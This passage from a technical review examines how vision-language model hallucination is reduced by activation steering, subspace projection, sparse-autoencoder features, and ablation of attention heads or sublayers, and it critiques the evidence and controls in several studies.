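Zhu and colleagues apply the projection to a whole subspace. Their method, MPD, applies a singular value decomposition to the activations of faithful captions and keeps the main 2,500 components as the faithful subspace. With P as the projection onto that subspace, the activations of the hallucinated captions, X_hall, leave the residual

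R = X_hall (I − P)

The printed formula builds P from the left singular vectors, so P would mix examples together. The explanation and the proof are only valid if P acts on features, as it does in the version written here.

MPD then compares each row of a layer's weight matrix with the residuals by cosine similarity. It selects the 6,000 most similar rows and removes from them every direction the residuals span. Zhu and colleagues report a reduction in altered parameters of 42 percent for mPLUG-Owl2 and 37 percent for MiniGPT-4, so most of the changes remain, although they describe the edited rows as a small share of the weights.

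They also prove that the residual estimates the hallucination signal better than a simple difference does. However, the proof defines the target as the part of the signal outside the faithful subspace, which is the only part that the projection can keep. Let H∥ be the part inside it, D the length of an activation, C the number of components kept and σ² the noise in each coordinate. If the target is the whole signal, their assumptions give these expected squared errors for N examples:

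projection: ‖H∥‖² + σ²(D − C)N

simple difference: 2σ²DN

Projection is then better only if ‖H∥‖² is less than σ²(D + C)N, because it removes noise but also discards any hallucination signal that resembles faithful description.

Taken literally, the published settings would normally also make MPD delete everything outside the faithful subspace from the weights it selects, which the paper does not discuss. An activation in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so a faithful subspace of 2,500 leaves 1,596. Finding 2,500 components takes at least 2,500 examples, and the residuals of that many hallucinated captions would normally span all 1,596 remaining dimensions. The hallucinated captions would then affect only which weights MPD selects. The faithful subspace comes entirely from captions, so features for arithmetic or translation may also lie outside it and be deleted.

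The caption results are nevertheless good:

| Model | Method | CHAIR_S (%) | CHAIR_I (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Unmodified | 20.4 | 7.1 | 15.72 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Nullu | 15.2 | 5.3 | 15.69 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | MPD | 12.8 | 4.2 | 15.31 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Unmodified | 32.4 | 12.2 | 14.57 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Nullu | 21.4 | 9.0 | 14.81 |
| MiniGPT-4 | MPD | 19.4 | 7.5 | 14.98 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | Unmodified | 22.9 | 8.6 | 15.01 |
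| mPLUG-Owl2 | Nullu | 15.6 | 5.8 | 15.45 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | MPD | 14.0 | 5.0 | 16.06 |

Zhu and colleagues capped these captions at 64 tokens, before the point where most errors appear. A gain at that length may not last in longer captions, as Wu and colleagues found with VTI. A separate MPD efficiency table lists a 128-token limit, but its CHAIR_S scores are identical to those from the 64-token test for every method, so it adds no evidence about longer captions. On AMBER, MPD lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's responses with an invented object only from 26.4 to 25.1 percent.

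### What the 97.4 percent rests on

Zhu and colleagues cite LLaVA-Bench and MME for their claim to preserve 97.4 percent of capability, but neither benchmark can be the source of that number. Every LLaVA-Bench score rose (on LLaVA-1.5, accuracy went from 5.59 to 6.39 out of 10), and the MME results cover only the four subtasks that measure hallucination.

The paper doesn't show how it calculated this figure, but it may come from LLaVA-1.5's BLEU score, which fell from 15.72 to 15.31, or 97.4 percent of its original value. If so, the figure measures how closely one model's short captions match human wording, and does not measure reading, counting or reasoning.

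The better evidence on capability is mixed. LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 35.7 to 36.5 percent on MMMU and from 10.1 to 11.0 percent on MathVision, a set of math problems with images. Both gains are small, but they are evidence against a large loss of reasoning ability. On MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 grades open-ended answers from 0 to 6, LLaVA-1.5's average fell from 2.26 to 1.57. The share of answers counted as hallucinated barely changed, from 60 to 58 percent. The text nevertheless describes MPD's score as the highest for every model.

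The results on HallusionBench, which tests for errors beyond the existence of objects, probably contain a copying mistake. The Nullu and MPD rows for mPLUG-Owl2 are identical to those for MiniGPT-4 in all five columns. As printed, MPD lowered mPLUG-Owl2's overall accuracy from 47.3 to 37.3 percent, but the paper's text reports an improvement on all three models. Until the table is corrected, it provides no evidence about mPLUG-Owl2. On LLaVA-1.5, MPD scored 44.3 percent, nearly the same as Nullu's 44.2.

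### REVIS removes the language prior

REVIS, Wu and colleagues' method, tries to strengthen visual information instead of removing errors. It uses 100 images with true and hallucinated captions, and records activations at the last token. The raw visual direction is the average activation for a true caption with its image, minus the average for the same caption without the image:

v_raw = mean(h_image, true − h_no image, true)

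A second direction represents guessing. It compares hallucinated captions with refusals such as "I don't see any image here", both without an image:

v_prior = mean(h_no image, hallucinated − h_no image, refusal)

REVIS then removes the part of the first direction that lies along the second:

v = v_raw − (v_raw · v_prior / ‖v_prior‖²) v_prior

It adds αv at one layer, and only to tokens that a similarity check flags as poorly grounded.

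Wu and colleagues found that adding v_raw made the model break down at an α of about 0.7. CHAIR fell to zero because the output was empty or repetitive. The projected direction worked at an α of 1.6, which they attribute to the removal of the language prior. But projection also shortens the vector, and they describe the two original directions as highly similar in deep layers. If the cosine similarity between those directions were 0.9, v would be 0.44 times as long as v_raw. An α of 1.6 would then move the activation about as far as an α of 0.7 does with v_raw. Comparing v and v_raw at equal shift lengths would show how much the projection itself helps.

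The direction may still contain more than visual evidence. At α = 1.5, LLaVA-1.5 answered a request for a description with just "image.jpg". Since v is an average over many images, it cannot contain the content of the current one, but it may partly encode that an image is present.

Wu and colleagues tested a range of strengths on Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| α | CHAIR_S (%) | CHAIR_I (%) | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
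| Unmodified | 31.0 | 8.13 | 70.18 |
| 1.0 | 27.0 | 7.28 | 73.12 |
| 1.2 | 26.0 | 6.62 | 72.11 |
| 1.4 | 29.0 | 7.33 | 71.06 |
| 1.6 | 25.0 | 8.23 | 72.16 |
| 1.8 | 30.0 | 8.90 | 69.45 |
| 2.0 | 29.0 | 8.33 | 69.95 |

They describe a smooth curve in which CHAIR_S is lowest at α = 1.6, at 25.0 percent, and rises to 29.0 at α = 2.0. But the scores go up and down, and with only 100 images, each caption changes the score by one percentage point, so the score at 1.6 is better than at 1.2 by a single caption. At 1.6, the share of invented mentions is also no lower than in the unmodified model. Under the constant-rate formula used earlier for caption length, a lower CHAIR_S without a lower share of invented mentions would mean that the captions mention about a quarter fewer objects. The formula implies no such drop at 1.2, so 1.2 looks like the safer choice.

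The MM-Vet gain from 70.18 to 72.16 equals about four of the benchmark's 218 questions. That is too small to be a clear improvement, but there is no sign of the damage that VTI caused. LLaVA-1.5's total fell from 35.92 to 33.53, with recognition dropping from 41.9 to 36.1 and spatial awareness rising from 26.9 to 34.7.

The choice of layer mattered more than the strength. REVIS searches backwards from the last layer and stops at the first one where, on a small calibration set, the model's correct answers match the visual direction better than its wrong answers do. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this picks layer 27. The results at α = 1.6 were:

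| Layer | CHAIR_S (%) | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 31.0 | 70.18 |
| 23 | 37.0 | 60.37 |
| 24 | 31.0 | 67.98 |
| 25 | 29.0 | 68.58 |
| 26 | 32.0 | 68.94 |
| 27 | 25.0 | 72.16 |

At layer 23, the same method increased hallucination and lowered the MM-Vet score by almost ten points. Part of the difference between layers may come from using the same α at every layer, since the length of v relative to the activations can vary.

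On LLaVA-1.5, moving the edit by one layer, from 30 to 31, raised the hallucination rate CHAIR_S from 30 to 51 percent and cut the MM-Vet capability score from 33.5 to 12.3. Wu and colleagues call the chosen layer 31 in their set-up section but 30 in their results, presumably because they number layers from one in the first and from zero in the second. Anyone reproducing the method needs to check which numbering the code uses.

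### Steering with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder can find separate features without subtracting averages. It is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction, or latent, is meant to represent one recognisable feature. *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation* (Hua, He and colleagues, 2025) used an existing autoencoder for layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B.

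They had the model caption COCO images and recorded the activation whenever it produced an object word, then labelled each object as real or invented. This gave 1,784 examples from the model's own mistakes. For each latent, they calculated how much more often it was active on invented objects than on real ones. The latent with the largest difference became the hallucination direction, and the one with the largest difference in favour of real objects became the faithful direction.

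Their method, SSL, adds the faithful direction to the image tokens and subtracts the hallucination direction from the generated tokens. It scales each shift to the length of the activation x:

x′ = x ± γ‖x‖ d / ‖d‖

At γ = 0.8, the shift is 80 percent as long as the activation, so an intervention that uses sparse features can still be large.

SSL lowered CHAIR_S from 29.6 to 25.2 percent on LLaVA-NeXT and from 49.4 to 41.1 on LLaVA-1.5, with almost no change in caption length. On InstructBLIP, CHAIR_S fell from 45.4 to 38.5 while captions became longer. But on LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4o graded answers out of 10, LLaVA-NeXT's score for detail fell from 6.03 to 5.27, and LLaVA-1.5's score for accuracy fell from 5.33 to 4.72. InstructBLIP improved slightly on both measures.

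The two latents measure hallucination imperfectly. A classifier using both told invented objects from real ones in 73 percent of held-out examples, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some of that accuracy may come from position. Invented objects tend to appear late in a caption, so a latent that tracks how far the caption has progressed would also be active more often on them.

It is also unclear why the directions transfer. Hua and colleagues took them from one model and applied them unchanged to two others, at different layers, although the same coordinate can represent different features in separately trained models. Reversing the signs increased hallucination in all three models, so the effect depends on which way the vectors point. Steering with randomly chosen latents at the same strength would show whether the choice of latents also matters.

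### When projection must fail

Projection can separate two features only if part of the unwanted one lies outside the space that the wanted ones occupy. In the earlier example, suppose the hallucinated captions had the activations (5, 0) and (7, 0). The difference would be (3, 0), entirely along the faithful axis, and projection would leave nothing. This could easily happen in practice, because a model that invents a chair may use the same "chair" feature as when it describes a real one.

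If the two features are nearly parallel, projection leaves a very short vector. For example, a difference of (3, 0.1) becomes (0, 0.1), and scaling it back to a useful length magnifies any estimation error. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this case but report that it did not arise in their experiments.

Projection also fails when an error depends on a combination of features. Suppose a model is asked whether a chair is present, and two coordinates describe its state. The first is +1 if the model is about to answer "yes" and −1 if it is about to answer "no". The second is +1 if the chair is there and −1 if it is not. The correct states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the wrong ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

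Both groups have the mean (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. No straight line separates them. Pairing the right and wrong answers about the same image gives differences of (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so the main component is the first axis. Removing that component deletes the answer, whether right or wrong. Adding a fixed vector moves all four states by the same amount, so correcting one kind of error moves the other kind further from its correct state.

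A later layer might compute whether the answer matches the image and store the result as a third coordinate. A flat boundary would then separate the groups again. Wu and colleagues did find that true and hallucinated captions form separate clusters only in the deep layers of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT. But they used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and can show separate clusters even where no flat boundary exists.

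Testing a linear classifier on held-out pairs is a more direct check, and it takes little compute to do before building an edit. The two examples in each pair should be similar in length and detail, or the classifier may succeed by detecting those differences instead of hallucination. For methods that protect a faithful subspace, the protected examples should also include questions about printed text, counting and arithmetic, because a subspace built only from captions does not protect those abilities.

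## Choose the layers and attention heads to suppress

An edit with a good direction can still fail if it is applied at the wrong layer or attention head. Moving the REVIS edit by one layer ruined LLaVA-1.5's answers. Methods that scale or remove whole components depend entirely on the choice of components.

### How activation patching ranks components

A component can carry information about hallucination without influencing the answer, and a classifier trained on its activations would flag it anyway. Activation patching tests influence by copying activations from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

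1. In the clean run, the model processes the original input and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a damaged or altered version of that input.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted input again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the stored clean one.

The usual score is the logit difference Δ, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. A component's indirect effect (IE) is the change that patching causes:

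IE = Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted

Dividing the change caused by patching a component by Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted gives the share of the original behaviour that the component restores. Suppose a photo has no dog, and "no" scores 4 higher than "yes" in the clean run but the two score the same once noise covers the image. If patching one attention head raises the difference to 1, that head restores a quarter of the effect. Repeating the patched run for every component allows them to be ranked by the share they restore.

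The ranking of layers and heads depends on the direction in which the researcher copies activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes copying clean activations into the corrupted run to restore a behaviour from copying corrupted activations into the clean run to break it. If an answer needs both components A and B, restoring either one alone has no effect, but breaking either one does. If A or B alone is enough, restoring either one has an effect, but breaking only one does not. Some heads also start doing a task only when another head fails. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, these backup heads compensated for about 70 percent of the loss, so the original head looked less important than it was.

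The kind of corruption also affects the results of patching. In GPT-2 XL, a text-only model, Zhang and Nanda found peaks two to five times as high when they added noise as when they swapped a key word for a similar one. On another task, they found different heads with the two methods. They suspect that noise puts the model in states it never normally reaches. For images, the counterpart of a word swap is a second realistic picture. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski, 2026) uses pairs of images in which two objects swap positions, so patching traces little other than the spatial relation.

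Finally, the result depends on which tokens the researcher patches. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched nine VLMs with activations from an image of the same object in a different colour. Patching the text tokens alone changed at most 2 percent of answers. In the three larger models, patching the image tokens alone reproduced the whole effect. A study that patched only text tokens could therefore have dismissed a layer that affects the answers.

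### Two groups of components in five models

Liu, Zhong and colleagues applied patching to whole attention and MLP sublayers, of which a 32-layer model has 64. They ran 1,000 adversarial POPE questions through each of five VLMs, corrupted the image tokens with strong noise and restored one sublayer at a time. They compared the effects on questions where the model correctly rejected an absent object with those on questions where it wrongly confirmed one. They kept the sublayers where the difference was statistically significant and larger than 0.3 standard deviations.

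Sublayers that affect correct answers more than hallucinated ones form the "grounding pathway", and those that affect hallucinated answers more form the "hallucination pathway". The grounding sublayers are mostly in the middle and late layers, while the hallucination sublayers cluster in the early and final layers.

To test these labels, they scaled down the output of the hallucination sublayers. They chose the scale s on 100 new questions and say the results come from 400 others. The hallucination rate in the table is the share of absent objects that the model identified as present. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, assuming that half of the questions are about objects that are present.

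| Model | Sublayers scaled | s | Hallucination rate (%) | POPE accuracy (%) | Present objects denied (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12 of 72 | 0.25 | 8.4 → 4.0 | 88.2 → 87.2 | 15.2 → 21.6 | 2.41 → 2.54 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 10 of 64 | 0.5 | 5.0 → 3.0 | 88.5 → 88.5 | 18.0 → 20.0 | 2.56 → 2.72 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 20 of 80 | 0.5 | 18.4 → 4.4 | 84.8 → 84.6 | 12.0 → 26.4 | 2.08 → 2.34 |
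| InternVL3-8B | 6 of 56 | 0.5 | 15.6 → 5.6 | 88.4 → 86.4 | 7.6 → 21.6 | 2.44 → 2.38 |
| InternVL3-14B | 16 of 96 | 0.5 | 15.5 → 9.0 | 88.0 → 87.8 | 8.5 → 15.4 | 2.39 → 2.36 |

Hallucination fell by 40 to 76 percent, and accuracy on the same kind of yes/no question about objects fell by no more than 2 points. The study did not test captioning, reading, counting or reasoning, so it does not show that general capability was preserved.

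As with VTI, the edit also shifted answers towards "no", which the accuracy figure does not show. Llama-3.2-Vision answered "no" for 12 percent of the objects that were in the images before the edit was applied, and for 26 percent afterwards. But its sensitivity, d′, also rose, as it did for Qwen3-VL and LLaVA. In the two InternVL3 models, d′ fell slightly, so their improvement came entirely from a stronger bias towards "no".

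Suppressing sublayers selected this way is likely to bias the model toward answering "no". When every question is about an absent object, the wrong answer is always "yes", so the comparison can't be used to distinguish sublayers that cause errors from sublayers that favor "yes" in general. Adding right and wrong answers about present objects would separate the two.

The patching results also don't fully support the name "hallucination pathway". On hallucinated answers, restoring one of these sublayers moved four of the five models slightly towards the correct answer on average. The push towards "yes" appeared on the questions the models got right.

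### LLaVA's ten sublayers

LLaVA's hallucination pathway contains 30 sublayers, almost half of the model. Halving the output of all 30 lowered the hallucination rate to 1.5 percent but also reduced accuracy by 9.0 points, which implies that the model incorrectly reported about 40 percent of the objects present as absent. Liu, Zhong and colleagues therefore tried suppressing only the k strongest sublayers.

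| Sublayers scaled | Hallucination rate (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 88.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 89.3 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 89.0 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 89.0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 88.5 |
| 15 | 4.0 | 88.8 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 84.0 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 79.5 |

Suppressing ten sublayers did not reduce accuracy, but the measured benefit comes from very few answers. The test has about 200 absent objects, so a fall in the error rate from 5.0 to 3.0 percent means about six errors instead of ten. Even if the edit corrected four answers and introduced no new errors, a sign test would give p = 0.125. There is even less evidence for the choice of k, because the unmodified model made only about five such errors on the selection questions.

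Choosing either the three or the five strongest sublayers raised the rate to 6.5 percent. That increase could be chance, but the effects of individual sublayers are a poor guide to their combined effect. When the researchers restored a whole pathway at once, the effect averaged only 32 percent of the sum of its members' individual effects, because the members carry much of the same information.

Some of the figures for the other models cannot come from 400 questions. For example, an accuracy of 84.6 percent is 423 right answers out of 500, but no whole number of right answers out of 400 rounds to 84.6 percent. The figures for Llama-3.2-Vision and InternVL3-8B, and the hallucination rates for Qwen3-VL, fit a set of 500 questions, which would include the 100 used to choose s. Any inflation of the results from this overlap is probably small, because there were only four values of s to choose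 from.

### Random, opposite and single-direction comparisons

In three of the models, the team also scaled the same number of randomly chosen sublayers, with five random draws for each model. Hallucination rose by 0.7, 1.1 and 7.2 points, so the reduction depends on which sublayers the edit suppresses. The chosen sublayers may specifically favour "yes" rather than cause errors of perception, since suppressing them could then also reduce hallucination when suppressing random ones doesn't. A better comparison would be to add a constant to the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores, as Bendre and colleagues did.

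The second control suppressed the opposite pathway by setting the grounding sublayers' output to zero. This reduced accuracy to 50 or 51 percent in every model. In four of them the hallucination rate was zero because the model answered "no" to every question. Someone who looked only at the hallucination rate would wrongly conclude that the intervention had worked perfectly.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues regard the contrast between the two pathways as evidence that they have distinct functions, but the comparison fully removes one and only partially suppresses the other. At s = 0.5, scaling the grounding sublayers changed accuracy by at most 2 points on the 100 selection questions. In InternVL3-14B it lowered the hallucination rate from 20 to 8 percent (ten errors to four), a larger relative fall than scaling the hallucination sublayers by the same amount produced in the main test. The comparison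 also lacked a random set of sublayers at s = 0, and removing any 11 to 29 sublayers might break a model.

Methods that use fixed directions generally reduced hallucination less than scaling did. Removing the difference between average activations on hallucinated and correct answers left the hallucination rate unchanged in one model and raised it by 1.0 and 1.5 points in two others. ITI, which steers attention heads along directions learned by classifiers, lowered the rate by an average of 4.1 points across the five models, compared with 7.4 for scaling. On InternVL3-8B, however, ITI lowered it by 11.0 points and scaling by 10.0.

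The researchers attribute this to hallucination having several dimensions in these sublayers. The strongest single direction captured only 45 to 69 percent of the variation they measured. The comparison with ITI is imperfect, though, because ITI acted on heads chosen from the whole model by classifier accuracy.

### Which other errors the edit reduces

The same sublayers and scales also reduced some errors on AMBER without further tuning. The table gives the change in the hallucination rate in percentage points, with a dash for changes of less than one point.

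| Model | Existence | Attribute | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −2.2 | – | −16.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | −3.0 | +1.5 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −10.8 | −9.5 | −6.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | −3.4 | −8.6 | −15.8 |
| InternVL3-14B | – | −1.5 | +1.0 |

Relation errors fell by 36 to 47 percent in three models, but attribute errors fell clearly in only two, by 17 and 23 percent. Liu, Zhong and colleagues suggest that invented objects and relations come from expectations about what usually goes together, whereas a wrong colour may come from poor visual detail.

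All the AMBER questions in this test have "no" as the true answer, so a bias towards answering "no" would also lower these rates. Such a bias is unlikely to be the only cause, since a uniform one should have reduced attribute errors as well. Testing true statements about the same attributes and relations would show how much of the transfer is not due to this bias.

### Heads that follow a false prompt

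Several 2026 studies suppress individual attention heads instead of whole sublayers. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that make a model accept a false number in the request. For example, they asked models to describe the four waterlilies in a photo that showed only three.

They replaced each head's output with its average, a method called mean ablation, and ranked heads by how often this made the model switch from the false number to the true one. They then ablated the top three heads in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in the other two models. The random heads in the table are equal in number to the chosen heads and come from the same layers.

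| Model | Repeats the false number (%) | With random heads ablated (%) | Gives the true number (%) | MM-Vet | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6 → 1.4 | 37.8 | 45.7 → 77.8 | 50.5 → 50.7 | 89.3 → 89.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5 → 3.2 | 54.6 | 37.7 → 70.7 | 43.9 → 42.8 | 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1 → 10.2 | 58.3 | 30.5 → 70.9 | 46.5 → 44.8 | 86.3 → 87.3 |

The side effects look small. On plain counting questions, LLaVA-OneVision improved by 4.4 points and the other models changed by about one point. Janus-Pro's drop on MM-Vet amounts to about four questions. Because the suppressed heads copy from the prompt, the researchers also tested whether the models could still copy when asked to, by telling them to repeat a sentence if the image contained a named object. Qwen2-VL's success rate fell from 100 to 96 percent, and the other models' rates did not change.

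Ablating the same heads also reduced acceptance of false colours, from 99.0 to 4.8 percent in LLaVA-OneVision and from 85.2 to 44.6 percent in Janus-Pro. Part of this reduction came from answers that named no colour. After the ablation, LLaVA-OneVision gave the right colour in 79 percent of answers and no colour in 16 percent.

LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different image encoders but the same underlying language model, and they share five of their top ten heads. The heads therefore probably come from the language model, where they may help it copy a name or number from a document into an answer. This is a reason to test the models on text alone as well, which the study did not do.

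Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, studied questions that presuppose an absent object. They ran each image with a misleading question and a neutral one, then copied one head at a time from the neutral run into the misleading run. For hallucinated answer y_h and factual answer y_f, the measure is:

L = log p(y_h) − log p(y_f)

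If replacing a head lowers L, that head was driving the hallucination, and if replacing it raises L, the head was resisting it. The driving effects were spread over many heads, while the resisting effects were concentrated in a few. The top five heads accounted for 27 percent of the total resisting effect but 14 percent of the total driving effect. Setting the driving heads to zero lowered hallucination in all five models, and setting the resisting heads to zero raised it. Setting the same number of randomly chosen heads to zero, averaged over five draws, left hallucination near its original rate.

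They chose the driving heads using object questions only. The next table shows how removing those heads affected each type of error. The last column comes from a version that removes them only when it detects a conflict between the question and the image. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Object errors | Attribute errors | Relation errors | Accuracy on neutral questions, conditional version |
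|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8 → 22.5 | 55.4 → 48.4 | 56.9 → 47.4 | 78.2 → 77.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5 → 25.9 | 55.7 → 44.3 | 58.8 → 55.5 | 74.7 → 74.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4 → 22.4 | 65.4 → 33.0 | 67.7 → 47.7 | 71.9 → 70.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0 → 42.9 | 84.9 → 59.1 | 80.3 → 62.3 | 73.5 → 68.8 |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4 → 66.1 | 94.3 → 77.4 | 92.5 → 79.5 | 63.4 → 56.9 |

Attribute errors fell in every model, unlike in the AMBER test, probably because the errors had a different cause. A head that passes on a question's false premise will do so whether the question presupposes a red car or a dog. Attribute errors that occur without a misleading question may be unrelated to such heads.

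The accuracy figures come from the conditional version, so they are little help in estimating how much accuracy would fall if the heads were removed permanently. The drop would probably be larger. The figures also depend on which language model graded the answers. LLaVA-7B lost 6.5 points when DeepSeek-V3.2 was the grader but only 1.5 when Llama-3.3-70B was. Jiang and colleagues did not measure unrelated abilities, such as reading or arithmetic.

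### The 32 heads in LLaVA-1.5

Sandhu and colleagues ranked LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 heads by how much their attention to the image dropped around invented objects. They then ablated candidates one at a time, measured the change in the probability of the invented word and kept the 32 with the largest effect. These heads are spread over 19 layers.

Ablation served only to choose the heads. The remedy is the fine-tuning and object-word penalty described earlier, which together cut CHAIR_S from 37.0 to 23.0 percent on 400 images but roughly halved caption length. The penalty alone lowered CHAIR_S to 31.0 percent and kept captions at about their original length. It also lowered CHAIR_I from 15.6 to 14.1 percent, but that difference could be due to chance.

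As a control, they fine-tuned 32 random heads with the same number in each layer. On 200 other images, CHAIR_S was 40.0 percent, no better than the unmodified model, while fine-tuning the chosen heads lowered it to 10.0 percent. However, fine-tuning the chosen heads gave 26.5 percent on the main 400 images. The 16.5-point gap is more than five standard errors, so something other than chance must differ between the two tests.

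Caption length is one possible explanation for the chosen heads' advantage over random heads. The fine-tuning used short human captions as the preferred answers, which encourages brevity, and the comparison with random heads includes no caption lengths. If captions stayed long after fine-tuning the random heads, the chosen heads may mainly be better at controlling when the model stops. The study also has no test of general capability beyond captioning.

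### Suppressing part of a head, or strengthening others

Removing a whole head discards whatever it carries from the image along with what it carries from the text. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, split each head's output into the two parts and scale only the second:

O′ = O_image + g · O_text, with 0 ≤ g ≤ 1

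If O_image = (3, 0) and O_text = (1, 4), the head's full output is (4, 4). Halving the full output gives (2, 2), while halving only the text part gives (3.5, 2) and leaves the image's contribution intact.

For each new token, the method uses one gradient calculation to estimate how the text and image parts of each attention head change the token's score. It considers only heads whose two parts change the score in opposite directions, and among these it picks the ones in which text has the most influence. Suppression is strongest where the text part raises the score and the image part lowers it.

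On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_S fell from 52.8 to 34.2 percent. Recall rose from 77.3 to 77.8 percent and length from 93.4 to 98.1, so the improvement did not come from shorter or less complete descriptions. Each token took 2.27 times as long to produce. Cheng and colleagues warn that the method may still make descriptions less rich where language knowledge is useful, and is not designed to correct errors in reading or perception.

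Their evidence on general capability is less convincing than the caption results. The MME score rose from 1,640 to 1,897, but *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,795 for the same unmodified model. If both totals cover all 14 subtasks, more than half of the gain may come from a low starting score. They also tuned the layer range on POPE's "popular" subset. The best accuracies in that search, 88.40 percent for LLaVA-1.5 and 87.63 percent for Qwen-VL-Chat, match the main results exactly, so those two scores are not independent tests.

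Chen and colleagues strengthen attention to the image in heads that focus on its informative parts, rather than suppressing anything. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S fell from 48.2 to 18.2 percent, and its MME scores rose slightly, from 1,472.5 to 1,483.9 for perception and from 322.5 to 327.9 for cognition.

Strengthening can also make a model's captions mention fewer of the objects in an image. In the paper, caption F1 barely changed for LLaVA-1.5 (76.4 to 76.7). But if precision is one minus CHAIR_I, the scores imply that recall fell from about 69 to 64 percent. The same calculation for Shikra-7B, another VLM, gives a fall from about 68 to 58 percent.

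### Controls for an ablation

Random heads used as a control should match the chosen heads in number and layer, undergo the same operation, and come from several draws. Even then, they are a weak comparison. Stöhr and colleagues patched every head in three VLMs and found that most had little effect on answers about spatial relations. If most heads have little effect on other tasks too, almost any influential set will outperform a random one. A stricter comparison would use heads that change the model's ordinary predictions just as much but that patching does not link to hallucination.

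The same suppression needs to be tested on the opposite set of heads, at the same strength. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) did the equivalent in PaliGemma-3B by removing the heads that contribute the most information from the image. Removing 10 heads made captions measurably worse, removing 20 lowered answer accuracy to 68 percent, and removing 50 reduced the model's output to generic descriptions. Removing heads that attend mainly to text is not safe either. Xi and colleagues found that altering such heads lowered general benchmark scores more than altering heads in the middle of their ranking.

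The replacement value can change the result too. A head's output is rarely zero, so setting it to zero can give later layers inputs unlike those they normally receive and cause damage unrelated to the head's function. Stöhr and colleagues therefore use the head's average output, with separate averages for image and text tokens. Jiang and colleagues also tried averages but returned to zero because the generated text became unstable. An effect that appears with both zero and average values is more likely to come from the information the head carries. A milder option is to halve the output, as in most of the pathway experiments.

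The selected heads or sublayers also need to stay similar when the data or threshold changes. Jiang and colleagues repeated their search on two halves of the data, and the top 30 heads overlapped by 80 percent for driving heads and 65 percent for resisting heads. In the pathway study, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations reduced the number of hallucination sublayers in InternVL3-14B from 20 to 9. Results for several thresholds would show whether the benefit depends on one arbitrary threshold.

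The most useful addition would be to run patching on the abilities that the edit should spare. In Ministral3-3B, ablating seven of the 832 heads removed more than 90 percent of the model's preference for the right spatial answer. Keeping only those seven heads did not preserve the preference, and in all three models, restoring half of it required keeping at least 71 percent of the heads. An ability can therefore depend on most of the model and still be lost when a few heads are removed.

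A suppression list that included those seven heads could ruin spatial answers while improving POPE scores. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar overlap between truthfulness and refusal. Before the edit, researchers could run the same patching on harmful requests and on questions about printed text, counting and position. This would identify shared heads, so researchers could leave them alone or at least know which benchmark to check first.

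## Choose the strength of the intervention

Once the direction and the site are fixed, the main setting left is the strength, α. If α is too low, the hallucinations remain, and if it is too high, the model may stop describing the image at all. No formula gives the right value, so researchers try several, which is called a sweep.

### How to run a sweep

1. Fix everything else: the direction, the layers or heads, the tokens that the edit reaches, the prompt, the token limit and the decoding method.
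2. Choose strengths that start at 0 and end at a value that clearly damages the model. Without a damaged end point, it is impossible to tell how close the chosen strength is to trouble.
3. Run every strength on the same validation images. Record hallucination, recall, caption length and at least one capability score.
4. Plot hallucination against capability, with one point for each strength.
5. Pick a point by a rule written down beforehand, then run that strength once on data that played no part in any earlier choice.

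The final run is necessary because the best of several noisy scores usually overstates true performance slightly. If five strengths were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would exceed the true score by about 1.2 standard errors on average. Strengths tested on the same images share much of their error, so the actual inflation is smaller.

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) steered language models that call software tools, in tests without images. They used a separate set of scenarios for each step: 35 to compute the direction, 16 to choose the layer, 17 to choose the strength and 40 for the final test. They kept all translations and variants of a request in the same set. The equivalent for a VLM is to keep all questions about one image in the same set.

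Stöhr and colleagues tried 33 strengths from 0 to 8 on half of their image pairs and tested the chosen one on the other half. Accuracy on spatial questions, averaged over three models, rose by 5.2 points on the first half and 5.3 on the second, so the choice did not overfit to the first half.

### A curve that breaks between 0.5 and 0.6

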